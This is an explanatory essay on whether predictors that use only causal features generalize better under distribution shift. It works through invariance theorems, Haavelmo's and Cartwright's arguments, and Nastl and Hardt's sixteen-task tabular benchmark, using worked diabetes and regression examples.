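# Do causal predictors generalize better under real distribution shift?

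## What a causal predictor is and what counts as generalizing

A predictive model learns from data gathered in one place and period, and people then use it in another. Its accuracy usually drops when they do. Researchers call the change in the data a distribution shift, and one long-standing proposal for coping with it is to predict an outcome only from the variables that cause it. A theorem supports the proposal: if the other variables may change without limit, a model built on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, put the idea to the test on sixteen prediction tasks with tabular data, where each row is typically a person and each column a fact about that person. Models that used every available column did better in new domains, and on no task did the causes alone win. (A domain is a population,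 place or period from which data come, such as a state, a hospital or a year.)

An experiment can't refute a theorem, so either some assumption of the theorem fails in these sixteen datasets, or the theorem and the experiment measure success differently. We need to define some terms to tell which explanation is right.

### Causes and effects of diabetes

One of the sixteen tasks is to predict whether a respondent to an American health survey has been diagnosed with diabetes. Nastl and Hardt used medical and social research to judge which of the 25 features are causes. They labeled education and past smoking as causes. Both are acknowledged risk factors, and it is hard to argue that diabetes affected how long someone stayed in school. High blood pressure is instead an effect, since diabetes raises the risk of it. Obesity could be argued to be a cause or an effect. It makes diabetes more likely,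 but insulin therapy can add weight, and a diagnosis gives people a reason to eat better. Nastl and Hardt were confident enough to label only four features as causes.

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Here, arrows run from education and past smoking to diabetes, and from diabetes to high blood pressure. The variables with arrows into diabetes are its causal parents. High blood pressure is an anti-causal feature because diabetes influences it. Whether a variable is a parent depends on what else is in the graph. Education presumably affects the body through things like diet and weight, and if all of those were added to the graph, education would no longer have a direct arrow to diabetes.

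A causal-feature predictor is a model that uses only the features someone has judged to be causes of the outcome, while an all-features predictor uses every available feature. Medical usage is looser. According to the *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (2024), Lemmon and colleagues use "causal predictor selection" for methods that may keep the outcome's effects as well as its causes, while Piccininni (2020) allows only the causes. The theorem concerns models that use only the causes.

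The argument for that choice uses two more terms. A mechanism is the process that sets a variable's value from its causes. An intervention replaces or alters one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 people have diabetes, and that doctors have recorded high blood pressure in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. A quarter of the people with the blood-pressure label (60 of 240) then have diabetes. Now the health authority lowers the reading at which doctors apply the label, so that it covers 75 of the people with diabetes and 425 of the rest. The same people have diabetes as before, but their share among people with the label falls to 15% (75 of 500). A model that had learned the one-in-four rate now overestimates the risk for people with the label, while the predictions of a model that used only education and smoking are unchanged and as accurate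 as before.

This may not hold when there is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. Childhood poverty, for example, can cut schooling short and also raise the risk of diabetes in other ways. If poverty is more common in one state than in another, the relationship between education and diabetes may differ across the two states even though education does affect diabetes risk. A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about the unmeasured one, as a home address does about poverty.

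### Two ways for the data to change

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

The first factor is how often each combination of feature values occurs. The second is how the outcome is distributed among people who share the same feature values. When P(X) differs between domains, that is covariate shift, or X-shift. When P(Y|X) differs, it is outcome-conditional shift, or Y|X-shift, which many papers call concept shift. With past smoking as the only feature, and invented numbers, the two look like this:

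| Group | State A (training data) | State B (covariate shift) | State C (outcome-conditional shift) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former smokers | 20% of people; 20% have diabetes | 60% of people; 20% have diabetes | 20% of people; 24% have diabetes |
| Everyone else | 80% of people; 10% have diabetes | 40% of people; 10% have diabetes | 80% of people; 14% have diabetes |

The overall diabetes rate is 12% in State A and 16% in both of the others, so you can't tell from the overall rate alone which kind of shift has happened. The difference matters a lot for the model, because its estimates for smokers and non-smokers are still correct in State B but four percentage points too low for both groups in State C.

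The kind of shift also depends on which features the data include, so a claim that P(Y|X) is stable is always about a particular list of features. Suppose obesity adds 20 percentage points to anyone's risk of diabetes in every state, and that 30% of people in State A are obese, against 50% in State C, among smokers and non-smokers alike. This difference alone produces the extra four points in both groups. If obesity is added as a feature, the two states have identical diabetes rates within each combination of smoking and obesity, so the outcome-conditional shift disappears and only a covariate shift remains.

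Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) make the same point with causal graphs in *When Shift Happens*. If an unmeasured variable acts only on the features, and the features act on the outcome, then a shift in that variable changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). If it acts on both the features and the outcome, P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together. They regard the second case as the usual one.

### What "better" can mean

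"Generalizes better" can mean at least three things, and a different predictor can be best under each. The accuracies below are invented. In each of the three states, 20% of people have diabetes.

| Model | Training state | New state, similar to the first | New state with a lower cut-off for high blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All features | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Causal features | 84% | 83% | 82% |
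| Always predicts "no diabetes" | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Generalizing better can mean having higher out-of-domain accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on data from a domain the model was not trained on. The all-features model is better by this measure in the similar state, with an accuracy of 87%.

Generalizing better can also mean losing less accuracy under shift. Nastl and Hardt define the shift gap as out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy, which is measured on held-out data from the training domains. A gap closer to zero means a smaller loss. In the similar state, the all-features model has a gap of −3 points, the causal model −1, and the constant predictor 0. The constant predictor is the best of the three by this measure, although it identifies no one with diabetes.

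This can happen with real data. Nastl and Hardt found that causal features had the smaller shift gap on just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and that the gap was smaller because the causal models predicted the majority label.

The shift gap also doesn't measure whether a relationship is stable. In the smoking example, the constant predictor's accuracy falls from 88% in State A to 84% in State B, although the diabetes rates among smokers and non-smokers are the same in both states. Its accuracy falls by the same four points in State C, where those rates did change. A shift gap is useful only alongside the accuracy it came from, and even then it doesn't show which factor of P(X, Y) changed.

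The remaining reading is worst-case error. Fix a set 𝒬 of test distributions that one is prepared to meet, and judge a model f by its expected loss on the least favourable of them:

sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model that minimizes this quantity is minimax optimal over 𝒬. Which model does better depends on what 𝒬 includes. With both new states in 𝒬, the causal model does better, because its worst accuracy is 82% and the all-features model's is 76%. Without the state with the lower cut-off, the all-features model does better on this criterion too, with a worst accuracy of 87% against the causal model's 83%.

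The theorem in favour of causal features uses the worst-case criterion. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, suggests thinking of causality itself in terms of optimizing a certain worst-case risk. Nastl and Hardt measured the other two quantities, on the domains available in their datasets, and they say that their results don't contradict the theory. Some of the apparent conflict may come from this difference in criteria. A hospital that wants a model for its own patients cares about accuracy on those patients, so a worst-case guarantee is of little use to it unless it has reason to think it could be the worst case.

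### Why anyone expected causes to be stable

The expectation is older than machine learning. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why simple relationships in economic data so often break down when used for prediction. He used the analogy of testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would give a very accurate relationship between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, which might be all a driver needs, but the relationship would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo called such relations autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

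Haavelmo's formal version is close to the modern one. It describes an economy by a system of equations, one for each mechanism. If we replace one equation and leave the rest alone, the others still hold by definition, but the formulas we got by solving the whole system will in general all change. Haavelmo called a relation derived by combining several others "confluent", and noted that it is usually less autonomous than its components and never more so. The diabetes rate among people with high blood pressure is confluent in this sense, because it depends on both the process that produces diabetes and the process that produces a blood-pressure label, and a change in either one alters it.

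Later work on causal prediction turned this into the assumption that the distribution of the outcome, given the complete set of its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on any variable other than the outcome. If a direct cause is left out of the set, that distribution may change. Relationships that stay the same in every domain under consideration are called invariant.

Haavelmo was more cautious about autonomy than some later enthusiasts. He called it a "highly relative" concept, because any system of relations might itself follow from a more basic one. He also distinguished autonomy, which concerns the changes a relation would survive if they happened, from persistence, which depends on which changes actually happen. A confluent relation can last for decades if nothing changes the parts it depends on. So an anti-causal feature like high blood pressure can be a good predictor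 in every state where doctors use the same cut-off.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a harder objection in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012). She argues that causal relationships are themselves often local, because they depend on underlying physical or social arrangements that differ from place to place. Her main case is a nutrition programme that combined extra food for young children with lessons for their mothers. Malnutrition fell in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and World Bank evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the design. Six years later, one assessment found malnutrition as common in the programme areas as elsewhere, even though caregivers there had learned some of what the lessons taught. Families had often given the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which went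 to someone else. The mothers who took the lessons often didn't buy or share out the food, because men did the shopping and, in some households, a mother-in-law was in charge.

Cartwright puts the general point in an equation for the outcome of an individual u:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)·X(u) + W(u)

X is the cause of interest, and W is the net contribution of other causes. The coefficient b(u) stands for all the supporting factors that X needs to have its effect, such as control over the family's food, so it can vary. The average effect carries over to another population only if the mix of supporting factors does too, or by luck. A different mix changes P(Y|X) even though X is a real cause.

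A relationship can also pass every test in one setting and still fail in another. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright and Efstathiou give the example of a pound coin that makes a vending machine drop a bag of crisps in Britain but jams a similar-looking machine in the United States. Varying the other causes inside the British machine would never reveal this, because the relationship depends on how the machine is built. Nastl and Hardt agree with Cartwright when they discuss their own results, and add the example of smaller classes, which seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee but much less so in California.

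Defenders of causal prediction respond, more or less as Haavelmo did, that if a relationship stops holding, we should look for the more basic one beneath it. Cartwright partly agrees, and thinks India and Bangladesh probably share a causal principle about mothers who control the food and children who actually eat more. But a predictor can use that principle only if someone recorded who controls the food, and a health survey with 25 columns will rarely include every variable of that kind.

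If the causes of diabetes act differently in different places, a predictor that uses only causal features is no longer guaranteed to generalize. But a predictor that uses all features depends on those same causes and also on the blood-pressure mechanism, so one would expect it to be at least as vulnerable to those differences. The objection can therefore explain why causal features did worse than the theory predicted, but not why adding the effects of diabetes to the model should help.

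## The proof that causal parents are the safest features under unlimited interventions

The theorem in favour of causal features has a short proof, and a small example makes it easier to follow.

### One cause and one effect

Let X1 be a cause of the outcome Y, and X2 an effect of it:

Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + n

X1, e and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 corresponds to smoking in the diabetes example, and X2 to high blood pressure. "Error" here means the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

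The causal predictor is X1 itself. It misses only e, so its error is 1. The best predictor with both features is their average, (X1 + X2)/2. Because X2 contains e, including it lowers the error in the training data to 0.5.

Now suppose that the mechanism of X2 changes and nothing else does. The causal predictor ignores X2, so its error stays at 1 in every domain. The error of the all-features predictor depends on the change:

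| Change to X2 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Where it beats the causal predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | Always |
| Shift by d: X2 = Y + n + d | 0.5 + d²/4 | d between −1.41 and 1.41 |
| New strength of effect: X2 = gY + n | [(1−g)² + (2−g)² + 1]/4 | g between 0.38 and 2.62 |
| Replacement by a fixed value: X2 = a | 1.25 + a²/4 | Never |

The all-features predictor stays more accurate than the causal one under fairly large shifts. The mean of X2 has to move by about four fifths of its training standard deviation of 1.73 before the two predictors tie. The effect of Y on X2 can also lose more than half its strength before that happens. If the effect instead grows to g = 1.5, the all-features predictor's error drops to 0.375, because X2 then carries a stronger signal about Y.

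Replacing X2 with a value that doesn't depend on Y is worse for the all-features predictor than shifting X2. Half of the prediction then comes from a number unrelated to the outcome, and the predictor has a larger error than the parents-only predictor whatever that number is. Shifting X2 also gives it a larger error if the shift is large enough, and that error can grow without limit.

### The theorem and its proof

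*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* cites Meinshausen's *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018) for the view of causality as protection against a worst case. Robust prediction methods typically guard against all test distributions within some fixed distance of the training distribution. The causal version described in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* instead uses the distributions that a causal model generates under perturbation. Bühlmann (2019) summarized the result in slides from a talk, writing that the causal parameter has the best worst-case loss over "very many" unseen scenarios.

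Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, gave a precise answer. Let S be a set of features and N the remaining ones. S is an invariant set if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in every training domain and in the test domain. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution with that same distribution of Y given S, apart from a technical condition on densities. Then the predictor

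f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

minimizes the worst-case squared error over 𝒫 among all continuous functions of all the features. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any rival predictor f, which may use every feature, and any distribution Q in 𝒫.
2. Build a new distribution P from Q. Keep the joint distribution of X_S and Y, but draw the other features independently of both, with the same frequencies as in Q. In symbols, p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N).
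3. P also belongs to 𝒫, because the distribution of Y given X_S is still the same.
4. Under P the features in N carry no information about Y, so no predictor can beat f_S. The error of f under P is therefore at least as large as the error of f_S under P.
5. The error of f_S is the same under P as under Q, because it depends only on X_S and Y.

So whatever error f_S makes somewhere in 𝒫, f makes at least as large an error somewhere in 𝒫. The worst case for f is therefore no better than that for f_S. The argument also works for the share of wrong predictions, which the sixteen-task comparison measured, if f_S predicts the most likely outcome instead of the average one.

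In the example, step 2 shuffles the X2 column. The error of (X1 + X2)/2 rises to 1.25 + 3/4 = 2, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The shuffled column contains the same values as before in different rows, so interventions can be "unlimited" without producing extreme values. It is enough that they can cut the link between the other features and the outcome entirely. For the diabetes survey, that would be a state where doctors assigned the high-blood-pressure label at random, at the usual overall rate. Nobody expects to find such a state, but the guarantee covers the worst case over a set that includes it.

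The theorem holds for any invariant set, whether or not its features are causes of Y. If the mechanism of X2 never changes, X1 and X2 together are also an invariant set, and the theorem then supports the predictor that uses all the features. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that the parents of Y are an invariant set if there are no hidden confounders and the domains differ only by interventions on variables other than Y. The parents are therefore the natural choice for someone who doesn't know which of the other mechanisms will change, but someone who knows that a particular symptom arises in the same way everywhere has good reason to keep it.

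Training data can show whether a set of features was invariant across the training domains, but not that it will be invariant in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume this, and believe that nobody can prove anything interesting about unseen domains without such an assumption.

They also looked at average error, in a model with an effect Z = γY + η, where each domain draws its own γ. If γ averages zero, leaving Z out is at least as good on average as fitting all features to the pooled data. Otherwise, their result favours leaving Z out only when γ varies enough between domains. In the example, if g varies across new domains with mean 1 and variance s², the average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is (1 + s²)/2, which stays below 1 until s² reaches 1. At that point, domains where the outcome has no effect on X2 (g = 0) are only one standard deviation from the mean.

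The experiments by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues are consistent with this. Using data on gene deletions, they predicted one gene's activity from that of other genes, then tested the predictions on an experiment that had directly altered one of the predictor genes. This test is close to the replacement row of the table. In the 269 cases where the altered gene correlated strongly with the target but did not cause it, a predictor built on an estimated invariant set made fewer severe mistakes than a regression on the pooled data. On a dataset of schools, it performed about as well as pooling. They suggest that the schools may not have differed enough.

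### Interventions when there are hidden confounders

The argument so far needs the distribution of Y given its measured causes to be the same everywhere, which may fail when there is a hidden confounder. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved a version that allows for them. Their model is

Y = f(X) + ξ

where f is the causal function, which describes how the features act on the outcome. The term ξ has mean zero and collects everything else, including hidden variables that may also affect X. Interventions may change how X arises, but f and the distribution of ξ stay as they are. X may include effects of the outcome, which f simply ignores. In the example, f(X1, X2) = X1 and ξ = e, and X2 counts as confounded with Y because e influences both.

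The error of any predictor h under an intervention i splits into three terms:

E_i[(Y − h(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − h(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E_i[ξ · (f(X) − h(X))]

The first term is the error added by departing from the causal function, and the second is the same under every intervention. The third is negative when the predictor uses the association between X and ξ. For the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 in the training data, the terms are 0.5, 1 and −1, which add to 0.5. For the causal function, the first and third terms are zero, so its error is Var(ξ) under every intervention.

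An intervention removes confounding if it makes X independent of the hidden variables. Assigning X at random does this, as does setting X2 to a fixed value in the example. The third term is then zero, so no predictor can have an error below Var(ξ). If the possible interventions include even one such intervention, every predictor's worst-case error is at least Var(ξ), and the causal function is minimax optimal.

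Shifts don't remove confounding. If X2 moves up by d, it is still associated with e, the third term is still −1, and the all-features predictor still benefits from it. The size of the intervention therefore matters here. For linear models, Christiansen and colleagues proved that the causal function is the only minimax solution if the interventions create unbounded variability in every direction of X. This means that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[XXᵀ], which is the average squared size of X along the direction where it is smallest, grows without limit.

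The proof first limits how far a better predictor can be from the causal function. Write D for the first term of the decomposition, the mean squared distance between the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third term can't be lower than −2√(D · Var(ξ)). If h does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, its error under each intervention is at most Var(ξ), and so

D + Var(ξ) − 2√(D · Var(ξ)) ≤ Var(ξ)

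which rearranges to D ≤ 4Var(ξ). Now take a linear predictor whose coefficients differ from the causal ones. Its distance D is at least the smallest eigenvalue times the squared difference in coefficients. As the eigenvalue grows without limit, D must eventually exceed 4Var(ξ), so the predictor can't have been as good as the causal function after all.

The proof requires interventions that are unlimited in every direction. If they never push X far along some direction, a predictor can depart from the causal coefficients along it with only a limited increase in error, and can still use the confounding to predict better. For example, large shifts in blood-pressure labels give no reason to correct for a confounder of education and diabetes.

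The bound D ≤ 4Var(ξ) holds for any set of interventions, whether or not the model is linear. In the example, though, it allows typical differences of 2 between the predictions, while the standard deviation of Y is only 1.41. The causal function may therefore be far from the best choice when interventions are limited. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) separates "infinite" from "finite" robustness on this point, and its finite frameworks include methods for shifts of bounded size, such as anchor regression, which a later section covers.

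The risk with those methods is that the developer misjudges the bound. Suppose a developer expects X2 to shift by no more than 1 in either direction. The best linear predictor for that range puts a weight of 2/3 on X1 and 1/3 on X2, and its error under a shift of d is (5 + d²)/9. Within the expected range, its error is at most 0.67, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Its error equals the causal predictor's at d = 2, twice the largest shift the developer expected, and rises to 4.6 at d = 6.

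Christiansen and colleagues proved that the minimax predictor for an assumed set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, provided the real interventions all lie within that set. If some lie outside it, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function, and in their linear example there is no limit to how much worse. They also constructed a family of models that fit the training data equally well but differ in how the hidden variable behaves under intervention. Every coefficient except the causal one can have arbitrarily large error in some model of the family. The causal coefficient isn't minimax optimal, but its error stays bounded.

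### The causal function and a regression on the causes

The guarantee for hidden confounders belongs to the causal function f. Nastl and Hardt fitted something else, as most experiments do: ordinary prediction models on the features they judged to be causes. Such a model estimates the average outcome among people with given feature values, which is

E[Y | X] = f(X) + E[ξ | X]

The last term is zero without confounding, so the two are the same. A hidden confounder usually makes them differ, even if every feature in X is a cause.

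Suppose a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the outcome, with X = H + u and Y = X + H + e, where H, u and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal function is X, because raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. A regression gives 1.5X, because people with a high X also tend to have a high H. The errors are:

| Situation | Causal function, X | Regression on the cause, 1.5X |
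| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 2 | 1.5 |
| X shifts by c | 2 | 1.5 + c²/4 |
| Random assignment of X, with the same variance | 2 | 2.5 |
| The average of H rises by m | 2 + m² | 1.5 + m²/4 |

The regression behaves a lot like the all-features predictor in the first example, although its only feature is a cause. It does better in the training data and under small shifts, and worse under large shifts or random assignment. An experiment that fits this regression therefore omits the information in the outcome's effects and still lacks the worst-case guarantee.

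In the last row, the causal function does worse than the regression however large the change is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model of Christiansen and colleagues doesn't allow interventions on H. But if H is something like childhood poverty, it may well be more common in one state than another. A later section examines whether such hidden variables explain the advantage of using all features.

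Experiments could estimate the causal function instead, but this usually requires more than a table of features and outcomes. In a linear model with normally distributed noise and a single confounded feature, many different causal functions are compatible with the training data. An instrumental variable can solve this problem if it influences X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. If X is education, a change in the school-leaving age might serve as the instrument.

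Someone who knows the causal function f perfectly over the range of the training data may not know it outside that range. Christiansen and colleagues proved that if f can be any continuous function, no guarantee is possible for interventions that push X outside the range. But if the slope of f is at most K, test values lie at most δ outside the range, and every intervention removes confounding, the worst-case error exceeds the best possible one by at most 4δ²K². With K = 1 and δ = 0.5, the excess could be as large as 1, equal to the entire error of the causal predictor in the first example.

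### Is causal structure necessary for generalization?

Fokoué (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from this line of work. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, he claims that any algorithm with guarantees outside its training distribution "must implicitly encode causal structure". He offers a "Statistical Necessity Theorem" in support, but it doesn't establish the claim.

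An algorithm counts as generalizing if there is some ε such that its error in every domain is at most R* + ε, where R* is the error of the best prediction from the causes. One problem with this definition is that it puts no limit on ε, so a predictor can qualify without encoding causal structure or anything else about the data. In the X1, Y, X2 example, if only the mechanism of X2 can change, a predictor that always answers 0 has an error of 2 in every domain. R* is 1, so this predictor qualifies with ε = 1.

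The part of the theorem meant to show necessity concerns "spurious" features, those whose relationship with the outcome changes in some domain. Fokoué states that any predictor using such a feature has a worst-case error above R*. He infers this from the fact that the relationship changes, but the change may be too small to raise the error that far. Suppose there are just two domains, one with X2 as in training and one with X2 shifted by 1. The relationship between X2 and Y differs between them, yet the worst-case error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.75, which is below R*. The proof also assumes that a feature with an unchanging relationship to the outcome must be causal, but an effect of the outcome can have one too, as long as nothing changes the mechanisms involved.

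His claim that the causal features suffice is closer to the established theorem, and it too requires a stable outcome mechanism and no hidden confounding. His claim that they are necessary can be repaired by assuming shifts so strong that in some domain the other features carry no information about the outcome. It then becomes, in effect, the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and shows only that causal features are needed for the best worst-case error over a set of domains that includes such a domain.

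### The six assumptions

For a model fitted on causal features to be the safest choice, six things have to be true.

- **All parents measured.** The features include every direct cause of the outcome. A missing cause does little harm if it is independent of the measured ones, simply adds to their effect and has the same distribution everywhere. Otherwise P(Y|X) for the causal features can differ between domains.
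- **Outcome mechanism unchanged.** The causes produce the outcome in the same way in every domain. In Cartwright's example, the nutrition lessons depended on who controlled the family's food, so this assumption failed between India and Bangladesh. It also shows up as a change in P(Y|X), so one can't tell it from a missing parent without measuring more variables.
- **Strong interventions on the other features.** The possible test domains include one where the other features lose their link to the outcome, or shifts of unlimited size. If the all-features predictor keeps its lead in every domain that people have reason to expect, this assumption probably fails.
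- **Parents correctly identified.** If someone mistakes an effect for a cause, the "causal" predictor is exposed to changes in that effect's mechanism. If someone leaves out a real cause, the predictor loses accuracy and may lose invariance as well. One check is to refit the model under other plausible labels.
- **Enough data.** The theorem is about the true average outcome for given causes, and a fitted model only approximates it. If accuracy is still climbing as the training set grows, or the test domain contains feature values that the training data lack, estimation error may explain a poor result.
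- **Worst-case error as the criterion.** The guarantee doesn't rule out that another predictor is more accurate on average, or in nearly every domain, including the particular ones in a benchmark.

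## Sixteen tabular tasks: causal features against all features

In a study presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Nastl and Hardt found that these assumptions do not hold closely enough in ordinary tabular data for causal features to be the better choice. To see which assumptions failed, we need to know what the researchers counted as a cause and how the new domains differed from the old ones.

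### Tasks and domains

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, argued that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data and lacked benchmarks for them. The other two tasks, on poverty and health care use, come from earlier work by Hardt and Kim. Every task is a yes-or-no prediction.

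One variable in each dataset separates the training data from the new domain. The diabetes task splits respondents by race, so the models learn from white respondents and are tested on everyone else. The table describes ten of the tasks. Nastl and Hardt give accuracies as plots, so the last column shows only the range marked on each plot's axis. That range covers the constant predictor as well as the models for each feature set.

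| Task | Training data → new domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Out-of-domain accuracy, marked range of the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions → New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 60–80% |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more → no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 95–96% |
| Public health insurance | No disability → disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | – | 40–70% |
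| Voting | Rest of the US → the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | White → all other groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 82.5–83.5% |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight → overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 60–62% |
| Correct answer in ASSISTments, an online learning tool | About 700 schools → 10 others | 15 | 13 | 9 | – | 50–60% |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – | 87–89% |
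| Raised lead level in a child's blood | Income above 1.3 times the poverty line → below | 7 | 6 | 5 | – | 91.5–92.5% |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens → non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 | 60–80% |

The choice of features matters much more for some tasks than for others. For income, it can make a difference of about twenty percentage points, while for diabetes the best model beats the constant predictor by roughly one point at most.

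### How the features were sorted

Nastl and Hardt labeled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes features that may be both cause and effect, and features that plausibly, but not certainly, affect the outcome. They applied the strict rule in reverse to label anti-causal features. Some columns, such as the survey year, are in none of these groups. They based the labels on published research, government sources and, for the intensive care data, a medical practitioner's advice.

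The strict rule leaves few useful predictors in some tasks. For deaths in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, none of which describes why the patient is in intensive care. The vital signs and blood tests are in the arguably causal set, which is so large because each measurement has several columns for each of 24 hours. The poverty task takes its features from the first wave of a survey and its outcome from the second, yet the strict set leaves out first-wave household income, presumably the best single predictor of household income in the second wave.

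Some of the causal labels are also open to dispute. In ASSISTments, the outcome is whether a student answers a problem correctly on the first attempt, and the causal set includes the number of attempts. But a student who gets the first attempt right doesn't need a second, so the outcome largely determines the number of attempts. That feature looks more like an anti-causal one under Nastl and Hardt's definition.

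### Training and choosing the models

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model: tree ensembles such as XGBoost, neural networks for tabular data, and methods designed to cope with changes between domains. Some of those methods need at least two sizeable training domains, which eight of the tasks have. They trained 23 kinds of model on those eight tasks and 12 on the other eight. With three feature sets and 50 settings per kind, the total was 42,000 models. The study did not include tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables, so it does not show whether pretraining changes the comparison.

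They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. This matches the situation of someone who uses a model in a new state before having any outcomes from there. For each feature set, they then kept the models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model with the same features is at least as good both in-domain and out-of-domain and better on one.

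This last step uses results from the new domain, so the reported out-of-domain accuracy for each feature set is the best among its surviving kinds of model. This inflates the accuracy of every feature set, so it probably matters little for the comparison. The all-features set may have a slight advantage, because Nastl and Hardt also added the best result from the original TableShift experiments, which presumably used all the columns.

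The 95% error bars reflect the number of people in the test data, not the choice of domain. The income task can give a very precise estimate of how models trained on eight regions perform in New England, but it is only one test of how well models transfer to a new region.

### Results

In all 16 tasks, up to error bars, the models with all features had the highest accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, and the models with arguably causal features beat those with strictly causal features.

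"Up to error bars" allows for ties, as in the task on lead in children's blood. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions among people with the outcome and the share among people without it, so a constant predictor scores 50%. The plotted range for the lead task runs only from about 48% to 52%, which means the models learned almost nothing from any of the feature sets. This task counts towards the sixteen but gives no real reason to prefer one set of features. The result for income is much more informative.

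In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models trained on causal features mostly predicted the majority label. The experiment shows that the known causes in those tasks are too weak to predict the outcome, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But because the models barely used their inputs, their results don't show whether the relationship between the causes and the outcome is stable under shift.

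The shift gap was significantly smaller for all features than for causal features in 7 of 16 tasks. Apart from the hospital mortality task mentioned earlier, the others showed no significant difference. This is more surprising than the accuracy result. More columns should help in the training domains, but people recommend causal features because they expect accuracy to drop less in other domains.

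The gaps with all features and with only the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in 15 of 16 tasks, partly because the two sets are often nearly the same. In the sepsis prediction task, for example, 39 of the 40 features are arguably causal.

### Why effects of the outcome helped

Nastl and Hardt labeled some features anti-causal in five tasks. On all five, models using only these features did no better in-domain than the constant predictor, and on two they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt call this "astounding".

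This is less strange because a feature can affect accuracy only if it moves someone's estimated probability across 50%. In the unemployment task, one anti-causal feature is whether the person worked last week. Most people who did not work last week are probably not unemployed in the official sense, because they are studying, caring for someone or not looking for a job. If 10% of them are unemployed, a model with only this column predicts "not unemployed" for everyone, just as the constant predictor does. Suppose that 10% of construction workers are also unemployed, but that the figure is 60% among construction workers who did not work last week. A model with both columns predicts "unemployed" for this last group, though neither column alone would change their prediction.

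This feature is also about as stable as an effect can be. Someone who worked last week isn't unemployed, more or less by definition, whether or not they have a high school diploma. The effect's mechanism hardly changes, so the theorem gives no reason to drop the feature.

The poverty task is harder to explain in this way. Its anti-causal features include food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. (Strictly, these are effects of earlier poverty, since they come from the first wave of the survey.) The models train on citizens and are tested on non-citizens, and US rules bar many non-citizens from these programmes, so the link between poverty and assistance should really be different in the new domain. This is one of the two tasks where the anti-causal features alone appear to have done so badly, and the other seems to be high blood pressure.

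Even so, adding the assistance columns helped. The example in the previous section suggests an explanation, since an effect of the outcome can lose more than half its strength and still improve a model's predictions. A non-citizen who receives food assistance is still likely to be poor. A model with only the assistance columns makes mistakes on the many poor people who receive nothing, but adding education and age can correct some of them.

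### The exception in ASSISTments

In one task, some smaller sets of features did beat the full set out-of-domain. All of them lacked the code that identifies the skill a problem tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so removing a cause improved the model in this case.

Nastl and Hardt leave the reason open, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the ten test schools. One possible explanation is estimation error. If the test schools often set problems on a skill that few training schools taught, the model's estimate for that skill comes from a handful of classes and may mostly reflect how good those classes were. The fifth assumption in the list above, enough data, would then fail for this column. Another possibility is that the same code stands for easier problems in some schools than in others,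 so the outcome mechanism differs. Adding training data for the rare skills could distinguish the two explanations, because the column should stop hurting performance if estimation error is the problem.

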